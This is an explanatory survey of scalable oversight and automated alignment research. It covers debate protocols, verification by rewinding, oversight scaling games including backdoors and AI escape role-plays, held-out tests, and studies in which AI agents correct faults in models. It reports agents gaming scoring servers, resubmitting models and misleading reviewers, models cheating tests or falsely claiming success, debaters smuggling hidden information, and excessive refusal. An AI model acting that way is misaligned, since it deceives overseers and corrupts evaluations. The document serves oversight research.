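Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in a blog post and its comments that people will remain necessary even if AI becomes the better judge, because people are the source of information about human values. A commenter objected that people contradict themselves from one context to another, and that a sufficiently capable model could predict what a committee of people would decide without the committee having to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that somebody would still have to check the predictions, and keep checking as values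 change, but conceded that people could be involved less if the predictions proved accurate. This leaves open how to test the predictions on questions that people answer inconsistently.

### Protocols with proven error limits

Theoretical work tries to design questioning procedures with a provable limit on how often the judge is wrong. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who reviews one model's claim by asking for details and checking them. The person rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it only if the passed checks provide enough evidence to reach a threshold fixed in advance. A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.

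Some mathematical problems have very efficient checks of this kind. To verify the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so its chance of passing five independent checks is at most 1 in 32. Other checks are much weaker, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If the schedule violates only one of 100 requirements, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of missing it, and the organiser would do better to go through the whole list once. Random checks are similarly weak for an obfuscated argument, which may have one flawed step among far too many to go through in full.

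More checks also increase the risk of rejecting a true claim, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If each round goes well 97% of the time, a true claim has an 86% chance of surviving five rounds and a 54% chance of surviving twenty. Zhang and colleagues show when a series of small checks can meet limits on both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones, although one large check of the same total effort cannot. But whether the checks meet those limits depends on how often a false claim passes a check and how often the person makes a mistake, and nobody knows either rate for most research claims. The paper's simulations used only language models. On difficult exam questions, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

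Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the judge takes away from a debate. For example, a debater who argues truthfully that a bridge is safe might choose the sound arguments that also make a rival builder look careless. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater reports a probability in each round and the verifier tolerates small errors. The debater can convey an unrelated fact by making every estimate slightly too high or slightly too low, with little risk of losing. Each estimate carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

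They propose that the opposing debater also look for deviations that persist across several rounds. This reduces how much a debater can convey, but it adds work for the verifier and protects only against the strategy they studied. They measure the information in the transcript, whether or not it changes anyone's mind, so the result does not show how strongly such a debate would influence a person.

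Debate also assumes that one debater argues for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, avoid this assumption by using a developer's ability to save and restore a model's state. Suppose a model claims a result from a long computation that queried a database thousands of times. The verifier saves the model's state after the computation and asks what the database returned for one query. It then restores the saved state and asks about another query. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to fit the first. The verifier compares the sampled answers with the database and asks further questions of the same kind to test whether the answers lead to the claimed result.

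The proof requires the computation to be robust, meaning its result would stay the same if a small share of the database answers changed. A wrong result therefore requires more than that share of answers to be wrong, and a large enough random sample will probably include one of them, as with spot checks. The method gives no such protection when a single answer can change the result, as in the prime number example. It also fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind, which could be a problem for agents with access to files or the internet.

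In a first experiment, the computations consulted a small program that recognises handwritten digits. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, while evaluating the largest computation directly would have taken 67 million. The permitted chance of accepting a wrong result was about one in a trillion. By the sampling formula, 76 queries are enough for this only if more than about 30% of the answers must be wrong before the result changes. In most real research questions, fewer wrong answers are likely to change the result.

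### When the overseer is much weaker

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is much less capable. Pairs of models played four games in which one model tried to defeat oversight and the other, the Guard, tried to stop it. The researchers rated each model's skill at each role on the Elo scale used in chess, where

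Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

They then related these ratings to each model's general ability, which they measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. On that scale, people would prefer a model to one rated 400 points lower in about 10 of 11 comparisons.

They used the fitted relationships to calculate how often nested oversight would succeed. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have a 90% chance of success have a 73% chance overall. The table shows the estimated success rates for a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

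| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success generally becomes less likely as the gap grows. Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other games, random play would almost never win.

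The games also differ in which side benefits from greater ability. In debate and the wargame, more capable Guards did better, while more capable opponents did not. In the code game, ability helped the attackers more than the Guards, because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no better hidden than those of weaker models. Engels and colleagues conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight in which ability helps the overseer more than the overseen model.

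The percentages are poor estimates of how often real oversight would fail. They extrapolate from single-step games and treat the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues instructed the models to deceive, and a model trained over a long period to defeat oversight might be much better at deception. The backdoors were in short programs and often obvious to people, whereas a real attacker could spread one over many files. In the wargame, another language model judged whether the escape plans worked, so a plan only had to be believable to that model. The debate game also assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, but two capable models might cooperate to mislead the judge.

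## Hidden tests in automated research

Hiding part of an evaluator from the generator can also make the evaluator stronger. A held-out test is one that the generator never sees and that nobody uses to steer its work. Schools similarly let pupils practise on past papers but set a new exam, because a good mark on a familiar paper might only reflect memory.

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. A model learns from the training data, the researchers compare versions of it on the validation data, and they measure the version they choose on the test data. The test data stay held out only as long as nobody uses them to choose anything.

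### How a test loses its value

Suppose a developer tries 150 training methods and tests each resulting model on the same 200 questions. If every model's true accuracy is 70%, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. If luck affects each model independently, the best score will be about 79%, but that model would average 70% on 200 new questions. The best score is biased upward for the same reason as in best-of-N sampling, and using more questions reduces the bias. With 20,000 questions, it would be less than one point.

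The bias can get worse when the generator sees its scores, because it can adapt its next attempt to the test. Kaggle, which runs data analysis competitions, scores entries repeatedly on one test set and only once on a second. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that comparing the two often reveals significant overfitting to the reused set, meaning that entries fit its quirks. Feedback can also reveal the answers. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment on recordings of Quran recitation in which the failure report initially showed coding agents the expected answers. For a second experiment, the researchers removed these answers and themselves scored the final programs on data that the agents had never used.

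Reusing held-out data often causes less overfitting than one might fear. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest this is because successful methods are usually simple to describe. They had a Claude agent develop a model using validation scores, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in at most 32 tokens. The fresh agent largely matched the first one's performance, even though a description that short can carry little information about the validation data.

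They also tried telling the agent only whether each new model beat the previous best. This worked at least as well as giving it the full score, and it limits how misleading the final score can be. If N is the number of different sequences of answers the agent could receive, n is the number of test examples and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding the margin, then

margin of error = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

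With 50 submissions, seven of which set a new best, N is about 14 million. The margin is then 4.7 percentage points on 5,000 examples but about 23.5 points on 200, which is too wide to be very useful.

The agents overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than on held-out data. A fresh agent working from a short description could not reproduce these gains, so failure to reproduce a result this way is a useful warning sign of overfitting.

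Noisy evaluation, like overfitting, can make a score misleading. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built agents for Kaggle-style competitions and used separate sets of hidden data to guide the search and to choose the final entry. The agents' average ranking improved from the 81.5th percentile after 24 hours to the 83.1st after 72, whereas earlier agents had got worse in long searches. The researchers conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, had caused the earlier decline. Choosing the final entry on separate data helps with both noise and overfitting, because a lucky score is unlikely to recur there.

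### Agents with unlimited attempts

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested what happens when AI agents do research with a hidden answer key and unlimited attempts. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had to find ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The score was

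performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the best possible student 80%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. In one extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

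Some agents also cheated, by extracting information about the answers from the scoring server or by solving tasks without the weak teacher. The researchers had not foreseen these methods, and agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the first. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the researchers detected and disqualified the cheating entries.

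The best method for judging chat answers also worked on new datasets, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. This was a single attempt with a simple way of scoring answers, so it is weak evidence against the method.

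A hidden test can also have the same flaw as the visible one. In mathematics and coding, the agents found accidental patterns in the data that revealed many of the answers. Methods that relied on these patterns also did well on the researchers' harder test questions, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

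### The safeguards in the August 2026 study

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, used much stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for ways to correct ten faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods and sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

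For example, one small model correctly answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but when asked to continue a text that names Sydney, it goes along with the mistake. The agents' best method trained the model on its own honest answers. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted claim was true, so the model learned to correct false claims without contradicting true ones.

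The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies k numbers and takes the k-th root, so an agent could not get a good score by mastering one benchmark and neglecting the others. Shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4, but their geometric mean is zero because their product is zero. Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.33, but their geometric mean is 0.2.

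The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, and a separate evaluator ran the tests and returned only overall scores. This made it harder for the agents to learn individual answers than in the earlier study. The evaluator also had a hidden benchmark for each fault, stored under a user account the agents could not read. Each hidden benchmark tested the same kind of fault in a different setting. For prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in the material a model is processing), the hidden benchmark involved a model using tools. For power seeking and privacy, it was a separate part of a benchmark the agents were already optimising for, which is a weaker test of whether a method works elsewhere.

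A capability check rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Without it, an agent might have made a model safer by making it less useful.

Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper explaining its method, its data and why it expected the method to work. The system locked the text before any results came in, so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards. One Claude monitor read the code to check that the method did not use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers. Another rejected papers that did not match the code.

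### What worked beyond the optimised benchmarks

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they optimised. More importantly, for all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. Nobody had used the hidden scores to choose these methods, so selection did not inflate them. If the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten improving would be about one in a thousand.

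For each fault, Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose one of the leading methods and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains persisted, though these results are slightly less independent because the hidden benchmark had helped to choose the methods. The researchers also ran a new test with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model writes scenarios to provoke a fault and a judge scores the worst behaviour. Models with the chosen methods applied did better than the original models in nearly every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios and judged the behaviour, so it may have missed some of the same problems as the Claude agents that designed the methods.

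Optimising several benchmarks at once was essential. When agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised a different benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks the teams had not seen. Many rejected methods scored well by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, and the worst resulting model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

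The same problem appeared when agents spent a week trying to correct ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed a check because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. The check worked because the researchers had expected this side effect, and no such check exists for side effects that nobody has thought of.

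A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. Most resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Others used training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to mislead the reviewer. One reached the top three for its fault, but none became a reported winner. The monitors may have missed some attempts, because they were Claude models like the agents and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic believes that they caught most of the cheating, since the agents still tend to reveal it in that reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

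### How much the scores overstate

As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the reported scores on the optimised benchmarks are too high, because each winner is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. For two faults, they also ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the three scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The methods near the middle therefore achieved nearly all the improvement. This could be partly because the top methods ranked higher by luck, or because such small models cannot become much safer.

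The capability check allowed substantial losses. It rejected a method only if the range of uncertainty around the trained model's score did not overlap the range around the original model's score. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop could be noise, but ten drops out of ten are as unlikely as the ten gains out of ten on the hidden benchmarks. If those gains are evidence that the methods made the model safer, the drops are evidence that they also made it worse at following instructions. Comparing the two models' answers to each question would detect smaller losses than comparing their total scores.

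The comparison with human researchers is also weaker than it appears. The 28 researchers had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. But the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents learned from about 150 attempts. The geometric mean also puts single attempts at a disadvantage, because failing to improve one benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

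For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with an average of 20% for six human proposals. But the 85% is an average of the best results from several searches. Anthropic also compares the agents' best method with the best human proposal, which is fairer, and there the agents' method did only 20% better. This evidence supports the more modest claim that agents can cheaply try many methods for people to examine further. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

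The first version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, contrasted an "objective benchmark" with fallible human judgement. The researchers later dropped "objective", and removed "reliably" from the title. The changes are sensible because language models grade the answers on some of the benchmarks, and even an exact score is only a proxy for how a model behaves in use. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

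### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Scalable oversight needs weaker models to improve stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the same ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and Petri scored the results. The researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more likely to recognise that it was being tested.

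The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but it is weak evidence that a weaker model can align a much stronger one. The two models scored close together, at 156 and 158, on a general index of capabilities. Sonnet 5 also optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer a held-out test, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 results. The released model's training had to cover more than these ten faults.

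A better test would score both models on a new benchmark that neither Sonnet 5 nor the researchers had used to choose anything. Developers would need a supply of such benchmarks, because each one loses some of its value when they use it to choose between models. They can write new benchmarks for deception or jailbreaks, where they can describe the fault and recognise it in an answer. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research also includes important tasks without such clear criteria.

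## Work whose quality has no reliable test

Benchmarks, software tests and formal proofs depend on someone being able to say what a good result looks like. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, are concerned with work where people cannot do this reliably. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts agree on the right answers, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

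Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. It is hard to write an exact rule for whether a photograph contains a bus, but almost anyone can tell by looking. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement of them is systematically flawed, as it can be when people decide which theory the evidence supports. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity.

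Disagreement among experts does not by itself make a task hard to supervise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of reviewing. Adding reviewers could reduce these errors if the errors are random. For example, if 11 reviewers are each wrong 30% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 8% of the time. But adding reviewers would not correct a mistake they all share, such as the belief among physicists in 1880 that light travels through an aether.

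Crisp tasks often contain fuzzy ones. In red teaming, for example, researchers try to make a model misbehave. The result may look like a yes or no, but someone still has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct the situation and how to interpret what the model did.

### How a false safety assessment could arise without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan similar to Leike's, in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research. Each generation of agents helps people work out how to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps assess its successor.

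They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves. They argue that the plan could still lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model, for these reasons:

1. The assessment has to be accurate as well as reassuring. If a developer puts the risk at 1% for each of many models, about one in a hundred of them should turn out to be scheming.

2. Nobody can directly measure what the assessment estimates. A developer cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models. Judging how much these reveal about the new model is a fuzzy task, and a hard one to supervise.

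3. The research will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people do it or agents trained on people's judgements.

4. Agents' errors are likely to be harder to spot than people's.

5. Experience may not correct the errors in time. Physicists could test the aether and abandon it, but an overconfident safety assessment might be contradicted only by a catastrophe.

They conclude that agents must learn to do these tasks reliably the first time, and that training them on human approval is not enough.

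There is some evidence for the third premise, but less than the cited figures might suggest. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Researchers caught all of these cases, so the figures measure how models behave on very hard tasks, not how many errors escape review. The mistakes that OSVerify found in eleven of OpenAI's mathematical preprints are better evidence because the company's own reviewers had missed them. If that happens in mathematics, where experts agree on what counts as a proof, it probably happens more often in work without clear criteria.

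The fifth premise depends on how the first serious failures occur. If misaligned models cause small, visible harms before they can cause large ones, developers will have some chance to learn from them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was a harmful failure that people noticed and could investigate. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because these models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. They doubt that methods tested on these models will keep working once models surpass people.

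### Whether agents' errors are harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fourth premise, and the evidence for them varies widely. The best-supported reason is that training a model for approval concentrates its errors where reviewers do not look. This happened in experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, although their tasks were not research. Human researchers also want reviewers' approval, but training can push a model towards it over far more attempts.

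Another reason is that agents may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", and the model under test would learn from the name what the test was for. Models can sometimes recognise a text's author from subtle clues, so a model might recognise an AI-written test by features that no reviewer would check. But an unfamiliar mistake is not necessarily hard to see. The file name is a made-up example, and anyone who looked at it would probably notice the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite no measurement of whether reviewers miss unfamiliar mistakes more often than familiar ones.

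Agents with the same training may also repeat each other's errors. Researchers have measured this overlap on exam questions, but apparently not on conclusions about alignment. The closest evidence is that AI reviewers of scientific papers repeat one another's criticisms more than human reviewers do, though many of those criticisms are correct. Human researchers also share assumptions, as the physicists did, so AI agents differ from them in degree.

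Agents could also produce research faster than people can check it, as has already happened with code at the software company that He and colleagues studied. More research also means more ways for results to depend on the same assumption, although this effect is inferred. A developer could limit the problem by using only as much research as people can review, but would lose much of the speed that made automation attractive.

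The last reason is that future systems might solve the alignment of superhuman AI using concepts that people lack, or patterns found in more data than anyone could read. Human science has a milder version of this problem. Most people cannot follow string theory, but some physicists can, and outsiders can judge those physicists by their record. A developer could refuse any safety argument that people cannot follow, like the client who sends back a program that does not obviously halt. This only helps if there is a safe design whose safety people can understand.

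The comparison with human research therefore remains untested. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research. They suggest studying such questions with tasks whose right answers are known. These could be tasks that experts can judge but other people cannot, as in sandwiching, or research projects completed after a model's training data ends. Giving reviewers an unlabelled mixture of human and AI work on these tasks would show whose errors they miss more often.

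### Combining results that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of why models behave as they do. If the developer treats the papers as independent, the risk will look much lower than it is.

Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. Each paper describes one test, which a non-scheming model always passes. All the tests rely on the same assumption about how scheming would show up, and this assumption is 90% likely to be right. If it is right, each test misses a scheming model half the time, independently of the others. If it is wrong, the tests never detect scheming. Each paper can then correctly report that its test has a 55% chance of missing a scheming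 model (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1).

If the model passes every test, then

risk of scheming = 0.2 × M / (0.2 × M + 0.8),

where M is the probability that all the tests miss a scheming model. Someone who treats n papers as independent would calculate M as 0.55ⁿ. The correct value is 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1, because the assumption fails for all the tests together or for none.

| Number of papers | Risk if treated as independent | Actual risk |
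|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

With ten papers, the actual risk is about 40 times the calculated risk, even though every paper reports its own uncertainty correctly. Ten more papers of the same kind would hardly change the actual risk. A single test that missed scheming just as often but did not rely on the shared assumption would reduce it from 2.5% to 1.4%. Research that raised confidence in the assumption from 90% to 99% would reduce it to about 0.3%. An agent that can run hundreds of similar experiments is therefore less useful here than one that can think of a different kind of experiment.

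This calculation is easy because the example specifies exactly what the papers share. Real studies may also share training data, methods, reviewers' biases and unstated assumptions. Comparing studies two at a time can miss a connection. If someone tosses two fair coins, the statements "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the two match" are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Overlaps can also appear suddenly. For example, many papers might set aside the possibility that a model could influence its own training, and their conclusions could all fail at once if the next model learns to do this.

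Human researchers have the same difficulty, as do forecasters and engineers who write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from these fields, such as diagrams that record which uncertainties depend on which, though a diagram helps only with dependencies that somebody has noticed. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses the papers, the developer has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having agents distil a large body of work into a few new studies that people can check. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and its success would show how much of that research the new studies had captured. This test would not reveal a mistake that runs through the original research.

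They also argue that existing oversight methods do not deal with this problem. Debate, for example, usually breaks a claim into steps that a judge can combine by deduction. But a safety assessment combines probabilities, so the judge would need to know how they overlap.

### Testing an AI-written method by experiment

A 2024 argument known as automation collapse challenges the idea that a developer could avoid judging the research by letting agents invent a method for training safe models and then testing the models it produces. The argument starts from a set of levels of automation, which Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* attributes to Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton. Irving also worked on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues.

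At the lowest level, people design the safety method and AI fills in details. At the next level, AI designs the method and people test it with experiments. At the third level, people also check the AI's reasoning for why the method works. At the highest level, people trust the AI's own assessment of when it is right. Transformer places current uses of AI in safety research, such as monitoring other models' reasoning, at the lowest level.

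The argument is that checking by experiment reduces to the lowest level. Suppose an agent tries thousands of training methods and keeps the one whose models pass a set of safety tests. If people trust the result because they understand why the chosen method is safe, they have checked the reasoning and not just the results. Otherwise, they need grounds to believe that the agent, search and tests together would reject any unsafe method. That combination is itself a safety method that people designed, with an AI filling in the details, so it needs the same justification as any other human design. The search may have made that justification harder to give.

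The August 2026 study of ten faults in AI models shows that such tests rely heavily on human understanding. Its check for excessive refusals worked because the researchers had anticipated that side effect.

One reply is that imperfect tests are enough, because the agent will not optimise against them hard enough to exploit their flaws. Limited optimisation pressure may well make the tests more trustworthy, as the measurements of overoptimisation suggest. But the developer's safety argument must then include a reason to think the pressure is low enough.

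One reader restated the original argument more simply, saying that people can learn whether a process is safe by examining its design or by running it and observing the results, and that either way they need reasoning that connects what they see to safety. That reasoning might sometimes be easy. If an agent searches for a faster way to sort a list, for example, people can use a formal proof that the program sorts correctly without knowing how the agent found the program. The case against relying on experiments is strongest for properties like scheming, where good behaviour in a test may not carry over to other situations.

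People who can explain why their tests would catch an unsafe method may also be able to use that explanation to design something simpler. Suppose a scheme is trustworthy because an agent can reliably find situations in which an unsafe model misbehaves. A developer could then train one model to search for such situations and another to behave well in them, without letting an agent redesign the entire training process. This simpler scheme would be easier to analyse and secure, and might work with weaker models. When a reader asked what less automation meant, the reply was mainly that people should restrict what the agent can do, with the concession that this may not always be possible and that the idea is hard to test while nobody has a well-developed argument for recognising correct automated safety work.

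Automating research could still be useful, since agents could run a human-designed scheme much faster than people could. The argument is only that experiments do not remove the need to understand why the scheme is safe.

### Judging the process as well as the output

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful, partly because he counts more things as evaluation. He includes both output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, and process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader could assess a string theory textbook by working through the physics, or by considering the authors' reputations and whether other physicists had reviewed it.

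People usually combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but those qualities are good evidence only if the suspect could not have invented such a story, and a superintelligent suspect could have. A manager's code review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but not bugs that a programmer has hidden on purpose, so the review is more informative when the manager knows the programmer's intentions.

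For AI agents, process-focused evaluation mostly means predicting how they will behave on work that people cannot judge. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test whether it does well at difficulty 2. If it does, that is some evidence that training at difficulty 2 would also carry over to difficulty 3. Researchers could also examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is trying to deceive them.

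The inference from one level to the next is uncertain because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure how well a skill has transferred to a task that nobody can mark. Their example is training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design good new ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the training may not help.

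Carlsmith divides research according to how people evaluate it. In some work, the main question is whether a number has improved, such as a model's score on a benchmark. In what he calls normal science, people interpret experiments, compare hypotheses with data and check mathematics. In conceptual research, they have no such tests when they need to judge the work, and mostly have to think and argue about it. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples. (Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but people could check its mathematics and predictions, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research in this sense.)

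He thinks much alignment research is normal science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. It has advantages over biology, because researchers can examine every part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. He would automate this empirical work first. The agents would then run large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work, so that people could automate that too.

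For example, researchers could train a model without some recent results in string theory, then have physicists from other fields try to reproduce those results with the model's help, using different oversight methods. The published results would show which methods worked. For forecasting, researchers could train a model only on data up to a certain date and ask it about later events. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether an oversight method helps people find them, though planted mistakes may differ from the ones models make on their own.

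Carlsmith compares this plan to building an AI that can do physics, which does not necessarily require doing a lot of physics first, so the plan is not circular. He also aims for agents as good as the best human researchers, and checking their work should be easier than checking a superintelligence's. Companies have commercial reasons to help, since they also want AI to do scientific and business work that is hard to evaluate.

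One objection is that normal science depends on conceptual thinking too. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter reported finding very different figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals. Collecting more figures does not show which measurement captures the quantity of interest. Carlsmith agreed that people have to interpret results, but replied that they can test their interpretations against many further experiments.

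This reply is convincing for questions that further experiments can settle, such as why a particular training method reduces flattery. It is less convincing on whether all the evidence together shows that a new model is safe. Carlsmith himself says any adequate safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of this themselves for the first agents that match top human researchers, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it one of the tasks that people do badly. Much of the disagreement is about how well people can make that estimate without help from the agents they are assessing.

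The plan also requires that what researchers learn about oversight in string theory or forecasting carry over to alignment, where there are no published answers to check against. And it requires that the agents not be scheming, because a scheming agent could behave well in every experiment on how it generalises. If the agents might be scheming, people would have to rely on checking the work itself, while making sure the agents were not holding back effort and preventing them from doing harm. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and thinks it is more feasible for empirical than for conceptual work.

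He also warns of practical obstacles. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. Companies would have to devote enough computing power and staff time to the research, and might have to slow the development of more capable models to leave time for it.

### Two unpublished research questions

Carlsmith's plan begins with agents that can do empirical research at the level of top human experts. Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

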